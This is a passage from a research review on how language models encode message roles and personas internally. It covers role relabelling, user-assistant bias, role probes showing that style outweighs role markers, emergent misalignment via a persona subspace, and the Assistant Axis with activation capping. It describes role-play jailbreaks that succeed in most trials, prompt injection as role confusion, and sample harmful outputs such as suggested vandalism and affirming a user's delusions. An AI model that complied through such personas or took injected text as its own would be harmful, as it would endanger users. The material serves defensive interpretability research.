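They do provide good evidence that the models weren't merely being more careful. Telling Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%, and asking it to restate and verify its intermediate results raised it only to 23.3%. In these trials the model recalculated correctly but rarely identified which step had been wrong. Chen and colleagues call the missing ability addressability, which means being able to treat a claim as a separate object to name and reject. Their explanation is that training rewards models far more for responding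 to other people's messages than to their own reasoning.

### Whether the answer survives

Final answers provide some evidence that relabelling leaves the task information intact. In the baseline, Qwen named the error in 16.7% of its replies but got the final answer right in 76.7%. Llama never named the error and was right 70.0% of the time. Relabelling changed final accuracy by between −13.3 and +16.7 points, and none of these changes was significant. This is roughly what we would expect if role were added on top of the task information, so that the source affected whether the model comments on 96 but not the calculation that leads to 80.

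With 30 problems, however, a sizeable loss could go undetected. When the false step appeared in memory, Llama's final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. When the same step appeared as calculator output, Llama named the error in only 3.3% of replies but got 86.7% of the answers right. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that openly replaces a wrong value sometimes commits to another wrong value. If so, the source of the claim affects the model's calculations as well as what it says about the error.

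In another of their experiments, the source clearly did affect the answer. They took maths problems that Qwen had solved correctly and planted a false value. Qwen adopted the value as its final answer 83.3% of the time when it appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory. Qwen had everything it needed to find the right answer in every case, so this is what we would expect if role acted as a gate. But role was not decisive by itself, since a single instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

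The same study's probe was too crude to reveal much about the mechanism. It used final-layer activations, averaged over all tokens of the relabelled text and the audit instruction, to predict whether the reply would name the error. Its accuracy was 57.3%, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. The study had only 150 examples of 8,192 numbers each, and the probe could easily have missed a signal at particular tokens or in earlier layers. The probe also predicted the outcome of a trial rather than the role, so its failure doesn't show that the final layer contains no role information. The average activation did shift slightly when the label changed.

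### Conflicting statements from user and assistant

A false product has the disadvantage that the model can check it. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed that possibility by using statements with no right answer. In their conversations the user might say that x is 12 and the assistant that x is 40, after which the user asks for the value of x. Other conversations assign colours to objects. The user's statement comes last in half of them and the assistant's in the other half, so a preference for recent statements cancels out. They score each model as

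(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where each N counts the answers that agree with one side. The score is 1 if the model always sides with the user, −1 if it always sides with the assistant, and 0 if it has no preference.

Most of the instruction-tuned models among the 52 tested favoured the user, while base models, which have had no chat training, and reasoning models were close to neutral. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025) list the results for each model in an earlier version of the paper. On the colour questions, GPT-4o agreed with the user 93.0% of the time and with the assistant 6.8%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the user 53.5% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 97.4%, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 59.8%.

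Fine-tuning experiments point to the same causes. Training on human preference data made two models side with the user more, and training on worked reasoning made them side with the user less. Pan and colleagues could also push the preference either way by rewarding agreement with one side. When they did this with colours, the models' answers about numbers also changed, and training on either topic changed which side the models took in philosophy debates. In the earlier version of the paper, they suggest that a shared dimension may control the preference. A single role direction would explain the transfer between tasks, but so would many other changes to the weights, and these experiments measured only outputs.

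The results for individual models make a single dimension less likely. GPT-5 agreed with the user on 85.4% of the colour questions but only 40.6% of the number questions, where it agreed with the assistant 51.2% of the time. Pan and colleagues report the average of the two tasks, in which GPT-5 appears to prefer the user modestly. But it is hard to describe this preference as one setting that applies whatever the content when it reverses between two such similar tasks.

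When two sources in these conversations disagree and nothing else is known, the model has to choose by source or by order, so role is part of the information it needs for the task. Steering along a role direction might therefore change the answer from 40 to 12 and still leave the task information intact. The right test of preservation would be whether both values, and which source gave each, could still be read from the activations.

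### Separating position, role and label

Moving text from one role to another usually also changes where it appears and what introduces it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these factors separately. They had agents running on Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 scenarios in which instructions conflict, such as an operator's policy that asks for one style of field names when the user asks for another. Fourteen open-weight models produced almost 1.9 million replies, and software checked which instruction each reply followed. Most of the models ran with reasoning both on and off, which gave 26 configurations.

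Position had a large effect. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, and 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. Splitting the instructions into separate messages can therefore change which one the model follows, even if their wording and roles stay the same.

The duplication control in the relabelling experiment rules out repetition and recency but not the message boundary, because its extra copy stayed inside the model's own turn, while a copy in a user or system message also began a new message. Conflicting instructions are different from false claims, so we can't subtract the effect Laddha and colleagues measured from the one Chen and colleagues reported. Pan and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their user and assistant statements are always in separate messages and alternate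 in which comes last.

To isolate the effect of role, Laddha and colleagues sent an operator's policy either as a real system message (for gpt-oss, the equivalent developer message) or as a user message with the same text and the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment". When the policy came after the conflicting instruction, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of decided cases if it had the real role, and in 54% to 63% if it had only the label. Position and label were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the role itself matters.

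The real role did not always help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the conversation won less often as a system message than as labelled user text. This drop occurred in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. No configuration showed it in formatting tasks, which offered no tools. The drop probably occurred because chat templates put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the policy sat beside them in the real role but came after them in the labelled version. The experiment therefore did not fully separate role from position, although it was designed to.

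Fixed wording also limits how far the results apply to ordinary conversations, where user messages and model replies usually differ in style as well as in their markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that style can outweigh the marker in a model's internal representation of who is speaking. An experiment that changes only the marker may therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of a role in normal use.

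### Finding the effect inside the network

With these qualifications, fixed-wording experiments can show that role changes behaviour, but not where in the network the change occurs. The same difference in replies could come from an early attention layer that processes user text differently, from a direction that persists through the whole message, or from late layers that make certain opening words more likely. To distinguish these, researchers have to record the activations for the same text under different roles and then change the activations that differ.

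Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open-weight models by placing each of 150 texts in an assistant, a user and a system message. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the user and system versions, a difference they call the self-index. When asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 models identified the assistant version as their own, and none of the other 12 did.

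They then edited this difference in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along them with the user version's. The models then answered "you", which counts as claiming the message, at most 7% of the time. Replacing values along eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The reverse edit, which gave a user message the assistant's values, was less consistent and closed between 9% and 126% of the gap.

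The edit also affected the model's role in a game that included no questions about authorship. In one message, the writer said they had chosen a secret number, so the model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and make a guess if the user did. In all nine combinations of model setting and instructions that allowed a fair test, at least one of the two edits shifted the model's role in the predicted direction, and neither shifted it the other way.

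The edits had little effect on answers that did not depend on the speaker. Li and colleagues asked the models which number came last in the message, or had them multiply a pair of two-digit numbers unrelated to the message. Every edited model was at least 93% correct, whatever the role and the edit. This evidence comes much closer to establishing the full claim about role directions than behaviour alone can, because the same few directions per layer carried a difference in message role, changed what the model did and left simple task answers almost unaffected.

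In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close a message and before the last third of the layers. An average over many tokens at the final layer, like the one Chen and colleagues used, could miss such a signal. The location is also more consistent with the signal acting as a gate than with it directly influencing the output words.

The questions about numbers are an easy test of whether the edit preserves information, though, because their answers don't depend on who wrote the message. A harder test would use the planted false value, 96, which Qwen2.5-72B accepted when it appeared in its own reasoning but rejected when it came from anyone else. If the same edit made a model reject 96 in its own reasoning, and a separate probe could still read 5, 16 and 80, that would connect the relabelling effect to a set of directions and show that the edit had preserved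 the information.

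## Reading role and persona from activations

Li and colleagues found the activations to edit by comparing the same text in different messages. A probe for role should also be trained on the same text in different messages, because in ordinary conversations almost everything about a text varies with its source. Users ask questions, assistants write explanations, and tools return tables and code. Suppose the training data had "What is 5 × 16?" in user messages and "5 × 16 is 80." in assistant messages. A probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the question mark, and we would learn nothing from its accuracy about how the model records who is speaking.

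### Training on identical text

The solution is to put the same text under every label. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and placed every passage in five kinds of message: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. At each layer they trained a probe on the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the markers themselves. For each role r, the probe computes

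P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. This extends the two-way logistic probe to several classes.

A probe can also infer a text's role from its position, because a reasoning model's answer usually comes after its reasoning and so appears later in the conversation. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues put random filler in the reasoning before each answer and a matching amount before the text in the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and also identified roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

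Topic, wording and format are the same for every role, so only the markers can explain the probe's success on the training passages. In other texts, the probe may still respond to other features. If changing the marker moves the activation by m and changing the style moves it by s, the probe's score for a role changes by w·m or w·s respectively, where w is the probe's weight vector for that role. Training makes w·m large, but it does little to constrain w·s if the new style is rare in the training passages. Web pages seldom read like a model's reasoning, so a probe trained on them could still respond strongly to that style.

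### Style outweighs the marker

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran the conversation with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to each text's original role. These averages come from one conversation and are not the percentage of tokens classified correctly.

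| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing the markers hardly affected the readings, even though the probes had learned only from differences in markers. False markers also made little difference. When the model's reasoning appeared in a user message, the probe gave it an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

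One conversation is a small sample, so the test was repeated with four models on 200 real conversations. Each model first rewrote the assistant's replies in its own style. This time the false marker labelled everything as tool output.

| Model | User text read as user, correct marker | User text read as user, tool marker | Assistant text read as assistant, correct marker | Assistant text read as assistant, tool marker |
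|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The figures for the tool marker stay above 75%, but they would be close to zero if the readings depended only on the marker. The pattern holds at every depth of the four models. Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode the style of a role and its marker as the same signal, and that style overrides the marker when the two conflict.

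Marking user text as tool output still raised its average probability of being tool output by 6 to 15 percentage points. A drop from near 100% is also a large change in odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability that the text came from the user fell from 99.7% to 87.6%, which reduced the odds from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The online summary of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* adds that just placing a reply in reasoning markers changes its structure and quality.

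The role probes may also have missed the tokens where the marker matters most. Li and colleagues found that their edits to gpt-oss and Qwen models worked mainly at the tokens that close a message, which the probes exclude. A model could represent the marker clearly at those tokens while its activations on the words inside the message mostly reflect style. Nobody seems to have tested this by probing the closing tokens of messages whose style conflicts with their marker.

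### Position and the system role

For the system role, position had a similar effect to style. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens after the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave the unmarked text at the beginning a nearly 100% probability of being a system message, and gave the real system message about 5%. The probes' training data did not link early text to the system role, so the association probably comes from the model, which almost always receives system messages at the start of a conversation.

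This fits the large position effects that Laddha and colleagues measured in models' replies. It may also explain why moving an instruction from a user message to a system message can have little effect. If the instruction appears at the same position in both cases, the model's internal representation may barely change.

The readings predict behaviour to some extent. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of the two role readings to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the system instruction or the user instruction in 160 prompts where the two conflicted. Given one prompt where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it did not, the ratio ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length and 50% for random guessing.

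### Same signal or overlapping signals

The claim that style and marker are "the same signal" is stronger than the probe readings support, because any activation change with a component along the probe's direction alters the reading. If style and marker change activations in quite different directions that both overlap with the probe's, the probe gives similar readings for both. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they qualify "same" as meaning up to overlapping linear projections.

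A replication on the forum LessWrong, *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, compared passages written in the style of a model's reasoning with plainer versions of the same passages. About 95% of the difference between their activations lay outside the probe's role axis, so the role reading missed most of the effect of style. The reading also no longer predicted the model's behaviour once style was held constant, which would make sense if style affected both the reading and the behaviour without one causing the other. Attempts to test this by steering have had mixed results. The replication found steering too weak to change behaviour, whereas *steering role confusion* reports that interventions on role representations did change it.

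On either interpretation, these results are evidence against a separate signal for message roles that depends on who produced the text and not on its style. Rewriting the text in another style changes the probe's reading more than relabelling it does. Steering along the probe's direction might therefore change how the model treats the text's style as well as its source.

Ye and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against the claim that role and task information are separate, because style is not task information. For example, "What is 5 × 16?" and "The user wants 5 × 16" differ in style but contain the same numbers. Ye and colleagues did not test whether changing the 16 to 17 alters the role reading, or whether the role direction overlaps with the directions that represent the product.

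### A persona subspace shared across subjects

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) also compared activations for identical text, but changed the description of the text's author to study personas. To explain emergent misalignment, the starting point of the gateway hypothesis, Nadaf looked for a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The search covered medicine, finance, sports and code.

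For each of 12 questions in a field, the model wrote one answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran this answer through the model twice. One system prompt described "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other described a cautious and helpful writer. Both runs used exactly the same answer tokens, so the difference

δ = mean(h, reckless) − mean(h, cautious)

could not come from anything the answer said. With 12 questions and 24 layers, each field produced 288 of these differences. Nadaf kept the four directions that together captured the most of their squared length, which gave a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations for each field.

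Some of the difference might reflect only that the prompt mentioned recklessness, as with the word "frustrated" in persona probes. Nadaf notes that the prompts also differ in length, and that the extraction alone cannot show whether the model would act on the description.

If persona information is separate from the subject under discussion, the four fields should yield similar subspaces. To compare two subspaces of dimension k, Nadaf uses

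overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

where θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. A floor and a wall, for example, share the line where they meet and are otherwise at right angles, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. By the k/d rule, two random subspaces would score 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

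The average overlap between persona subspaces from different fields was 0.513, about 657 times the chance value. It ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports, so no single pair of similar fields explains the average. A typical angle between two of these subspaces is about 45 degrees. This indicates a substantial shared component, but almost half of each subspace lies outside the other. Some of this half may be noise from having only 12 questions. The rest would be subject-dependent encoding of recklessness, which a fully separate persona channel would not have.

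Nadaf also combined the four subspaces into an eight-dimensional shared core, which contains 89% to 94% of each. These percentages overstate how much the subspaces share, because Nadaf fitted the core to the same 16 directions it summarises. Even if the four subspaces had nothing in common, the core would contain half of those directions on average.

### How much of the persona is style or topic

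Chance is too low a baseline here, as it is for single directions. For a better comparison, Nadaf repeated the whole procedure with prompts that changed the described style, such as formal or casual, or the described topic. The answers were again identical within each pair.

| Comparison | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspaces from different fields | 0.513 | 0.00078 |
| Style subspaces from different fields | 0.801 | 0.00078 |
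| Topic subspaces from different fields | 0.455 | 0.00078 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 | 0.00156 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 | 0.00156 |

The style subspaces agreed across fields more than the persona subspaces did, and the topic subspaces agreed almost as much as the persona ones. High overlap between fields is therefore common to all three, and most of the factor of 657 would probably come from any consistent change of prompt. Nadaf points out that the comparison with style can also mislead in the other direction, because formality looks much the same in medicine and in code and so would score high whether or not persona was just a kind of style.

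In the last two rows, the style core captures about 18% of the persona core on average (an overlap of 0.182), and the figure for topic is about 10%. Before running the comparison, Nadaf had decided to treat persona as distinct if the overlap was below 0.30 and the agreement between fields was more than twice the overlap. Both conditions held. The size of the gap between the agreement of 0.513 and the overlap of 0.182 means little, however, because the first compares four-dimensional subspaces and the second compares eight-dimensional ones.

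Neither figure is close to zero, and the style figure is more than 100 times its chance value. The squared cosines between the persona and style cores add up to 8 × 0.182, or about 1.46. One fully shared direction and half of another would produce about this total. Nadaf finds that only the first one or two of the eight comparisons are appreciable, so the overlap is concentrated in a few directions. Intervening along most persona directions would therefore have little effect on the style readings, but intervening along the shared ones could change style a great deal. Nadaf attributes the overlap to reckless authors also writing somewhat differently.

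For topic, the squared cosines add up to about 0.78, less than one fully shared direction. This is some evidence for separation, but topic is a crude substitute for task information. The topic prompts changed the subject the model predicted, not a quantity needed for a calculation, such as the 16 in 5 × 16. The persona core could have no overlap with the topic directions and still overlap with the directions that hold the product.

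### What removing the persona subspace did

Nadaf also removed the subspace to test whether it affects the model's behavior, because a subspace can be shared across fields and distinct from style without doing so. After the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful, according to a judge model. Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning while projecting out four persona directions at each of three layers on every pass, and the rate fell to 0.0% across 2,100 answers. Projecting out random subspaces of the same dimension instead gave a rate of 27.5%.

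Projecting out the subspace had much less effect after fine-tuning than during it. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and projected out the subspace only while the model answered questions, harmful answers fell by just 36%. The subspace therefore seems more important for acquiring the harmful persona than for expressing it. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

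The tests provide weaker evidence about whether the projection preserves task performance. Projecting out the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, which was giving bad advice, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This drop is not independent evidence of lost task performance, because the score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result and had to fall if the model became harmless. A model fine-tuned on benign data kept a perfect score under the same projection, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence either, because that score also came from the alignment ratings. The answers became more coherent, so the projection did not cause obvious damage, but Nadaf ran no test of general ability.

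The random control matched the number of dimensions removed, but not how much of the activation's length they contained. A persona subspace probably contains more of that length than a random one, so part of the effect of removing it could come from the size of the change. All of these results also come from a single model.

### From worried parent to central bank governor

Many roles differ by degree, unlike a reckless adviser and a cautious one, who are opposites. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) arranged 75 roles in five levels by the scale at which each role makes decisions. Examples from each level, starting with the individual level, are a worried parent, a community organiser, a hospital administrator, a central bank governor and the president of the World Bank. The models answered 240 questions in every role, under five versions of the role's prompt, giving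 90,000 responses per model.

They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean for the two lowest levels from the mean for the two highest. The middle level played no part in the calculation. These are the average positions along the resulting axis at layer 18:

| Model | Individual | Community | Organisation | Institution | Nation or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 11.11 | 17.25 | 22.61 | 23.26 |
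| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.88 | 1.21 | 2.14 | 3.21 | 3.34 |

All five levels appear in the right order in both models. This partly follows from how the axis was built, as the difference between high and low levels. The informative results are the middle level's position and the order within each end, although the top two levels are barely distinguishable. To account for the axis's construction, Qin and colleagues rebuilt it from shuffled labels. Compared with these shuffled axes, neither the strength of the ordering nor the gap between the top two levels was significant.

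The same analysis worked on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Qin and colleagues computed a new axis for each model, so "transfer" here means that each model has an axis of this kind. Five people who did not know the original labels independently sorted the roles, and their median label matched the original for 88% of the roles. The order of the levels stayed the same under the new labels.

In the two 8B models, the scale axis was almost parallel to the direction along which the 75 roles varied most, with cosines of 0.97 and 0.96. *The Assistant Axis* used a different set of characters and found that the main direction separated the default assistant from the others. The cosine between the scale axis and the assistant axis was only 0.23 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama. The main direction evidently depends on which characters the researchers choose, and a set chosen to span five social scales will naturally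 vary a lot by scale. The high cosines therefore do not show that scale is the main dimension of personas in general.

### The same answer under 75 roles

An axis computed from responses given in different roles might reflect vocabulary, since a central bank governor talks about inflation and regulation while a worried parent talks about children. To test this, Qin and colleagues ran the same answer, written by the default assistant, through the model after each of the 75 role prompts. The rank correlation between a role's level and its position on the axis was 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama (1 is a perfect ordering). The ordering therefore does not require differently worded responses, although the role prompts still differed in wording.

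The effect was much weaker during the identical answer than at the prompt. In a further experiment with roles from eight fields, Qin and colleagues also varied how emotional and how formal each role was. At the end of the role prompt, scale explained 94% of the variation in Qwen's readings that these other factors left over, and 74% in Llama's. While the models processed the identical answer, scale explained only 3.6% for Qwen and 15.3% for Llama. The average readings still put the roles in the correct order of scale, but other properties of the activation influenced the readings more.

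The direction also changed as the model moved from reading its instructions to answering. In Qwen, the axis computed at the end of the role prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the one computed from ordinary responses. A probe trained at one position in the text may therefore fail at another, even if the activations there still contain information about the role.

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, they added four times the difference vector at layer 18 while the model wrote. On 12 questions that allowed a local or personal answer, a judge model scored the scale of the replies from 1 to 5. Llama's average rose from 2.00 to 3.17, and Qwen's from 2.17 to 2.67. Subtracting the vector lowered the averages to 1.58 and 2.00. On 40 general questions about social policy, Qwen already scored 4.90 without steering, so its score could barely increase. Subtracting the vector lowered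 Llama's score from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of its replies became repetitive or incoherent.

Scale is a harder test than frustration for the claim that role and task information are separate, because changing the scale of a role can change which answer is appropriate. A frustrated assistant should still answer 80. But when the question is about rising housing costs, steering a model towards the individual end produces advice to find a roommate, and steering it towards the other end produces proposals for regulatory reform. Qin and colleagues did not score factual accuracy, so their results don't show whether steering affects the model's knowledge of rents and regulations.

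### Descriptions of a style and text written in it

The evidence suggests that models keep personas partly separate from style and topic but infer message roles largely from style, though this contrast may come more from the experiments than from the models. Nadaf's style prompts described a formal or casual writer and then showed the model the same neutral answer, so the model never processed formal and casual versions of the text. The overlap of 0.182 is therefore between the effect of being told about a persona and the effect of being told about a style.

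Ye and colleagues tested whether the actual style of a text could override the markers indicating its source. The equivalent test for personas would put recklessly worded advice after a prompt that describes a cautious author. If the persona read from the activations followed the wording, persona directions, despite their small geometric overlap with described style, would have the same weakness as the message-role directions. Ye and colleagues speculate that the tone of an enthusiastic web page could alter a model's own persona in this way, but they have not tested it.

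A fixed probe may also be unreliable when the persona changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under several personas and found that models encoded the same trait differently under each. If this also applies to task information, a probe that finds the product, 80, under the plain instruction could miss it under the frustrated one because the encoding has shifted, even though the model can still use it.

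## Steering along a role direction

If role information is separate from task information, steering along a role direction should change the model's manner but not the quality of its answers. An experiment can confirm this more convincingly if its test of the answers is more demanding.

### Building the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues investigated where the default assistant sits among the characters a model can play. They used another model to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would probably answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role from each model.

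A judge model marked whether each reply played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all, and Lu and colleagues dropped the last group. They averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all tokens of the remaining replies, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They computed the default assistant's average from its replies to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

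They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It took four components to account for 70% of the variation among Gemma's role vectors, eight for Qwen's and 19 for Llama's. The main component was similar in all three models, with roles like analyst and consultant at one end and roles like bard and trickster at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this component, but nearer the middle of the others.

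The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

v = mean(h, default assistant) − mean(role vectors, full role-play)

At the middle layer, the difference in means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main component in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference in means for other models, because the main component in those models may capture something else. The main component did capture something else for the 75 roles that Qin and colleagues arranged by social scale.

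Unlike Nadaf's persona subspace, this axis comes from replies whose wording differs between roles, so it may capture some content as well as character. Across 18,777 assistant replies in ordinary chat, the components of the persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. But most of those replies presumably came from the default character, so some of the variation along the persona components probably reflects content too.

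### Steering towards and away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually adopt while still identifying themselves as AIs. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named its developer, Alibaba, but it gave São Paulo as its birthplace when steered away from the assistant. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

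Steering in the other direction, towards the assistant, significantly reduced harmful replies to 1,100 test prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model, whereas the same kinds of request without a character succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The steered models rarely refused outright and more often answered a milder version of the question. In the role of an eco-extremist, Llama normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks as ways to disrupt a business, but with steering it suggested boycotts.

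These results are good evidence for modulation but weaker evidence for preservation, because advice to organise a boycott differs from advice to commit sabotage in content, not just tone. Llama presumably still had the information about vandalism and used other information instead. The experiment can't confirm this because it has no answer, like 80, that should stay the same whatever the character.

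The direction also seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues took it from chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. When steered towards the assistant, the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to" more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a spiritual calling. Chat training may therefore build the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model had already learned to imitate.

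### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move along the axis without being steered. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. All three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or turned to the nature of AI.

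The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, so a reply's position depends heavily on the content of the conversation. This does not prove that the axis stores content, since a request for code may call for the assistant character. But anyone who uses the axis to monitor a model's persona in ordinary conversations will partly be measuring the topic.

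Lu and colleagues also had the models play one of the 275 roles for a turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance along the axis does not identify the character, though. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

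### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, including those that need no correction. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading τ along the axis and raised only the activations that fell below it:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1 and points towards the assistant. They call this activation capping, although in this form it sets a floor. Suppose v = (1, 0), τ = 4 and h = (1, 5). The reading is 1, the minimum of 1 − 4 and 0 is −3, and the result is (4, 5). An activation of (6, 5) stays the same, because 6 is already above the floor.

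Useful effects required capping several neighbouring layers together. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from their role-play and default replies, which was close to the default assistant's average. The cap therefore probably also alters many activations in ordinary replies, though only slightly.

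With these settings, harmful replies to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%. Qwen could still play a role with the cap in place. When a user asked it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, it took the part but steered the conversation towards legal alternatives or refused. In another conversation, without the cap, Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions about AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

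### What the capability scores cover

Lu and colleagues report that capping achieved this reduction without impairing the models' capabilities, which they measured on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge in many fields | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematical word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

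Some settings slightly improved a few of the scores. Results on four benchmarks are better evidence than a result on one, and GSM8k is close to the running example of 5 × 16. But Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, added up the percentage changes on these four benchmarks, and picked a setting that cut harmful replies without lowering the total. The reported scores come from the same benchmarks and harmful prompts, so the trade-off would probably look a little worse on new questions. They report capping results only for Qwen and Llama, not for Gemma.

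A larger gap is that the benchmarks and the harmful prompts tested different situations. The benchmark scores show that the cap does little damage when a model answers ordinary questions, but not whether a model playing an insider trader could solve the same math problems before and after the cap pulls it back towards the assistant. Testing that would require giving the model GSM8k problems while it is in character.

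### Trait vectors and multiple-choice tests

The Assistant Axis builds on *Persona Vectors* (2025), which extracts directions for single traits such as malice or flattery. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Steering at the Source*. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it, and ask the model 20 questions under each prompt. The trait vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of 100 replies, averaged over all their tokens.

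*Persona Vectors* also proposed steering during fine-tuning to prevent a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Run-time steering changes every reply, including those that would never have shown the trait. If the steering happens only during training, the finished model runs without an added vector, but the training may have changed what the model knows. The timing can also affect how well an intervention works, as it did when Nadaf projected out a persona subspace.

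Izawa and colleagues measured how run-time steering affects the rest of the model. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from malice, flattery, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Strong enough steering in either direction made the text incoherent, but amplifying a trait did so at much lower strengths than suppressing it.

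They also gave the steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For every trait except hallucination, scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the models' written replies had become incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but only after the replies had become incoherent.

MMLU is a weak test of whether steering leaves a model usable, because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which gives the model little opportunity to go wrong. A model that picks 80 from four options but then can't write an intelligible sentence about it has kept the information only in a limited sense, so this result is not strong support for preservation. A study that reports only MMLU may miss serious damage.

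### Tracing persona to a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from steering in the residual stream. The stream collects the output of every earlier layer, so a difference in means computed there may include much besides the trait. They therefore looked for the components that write the trait into the stream.

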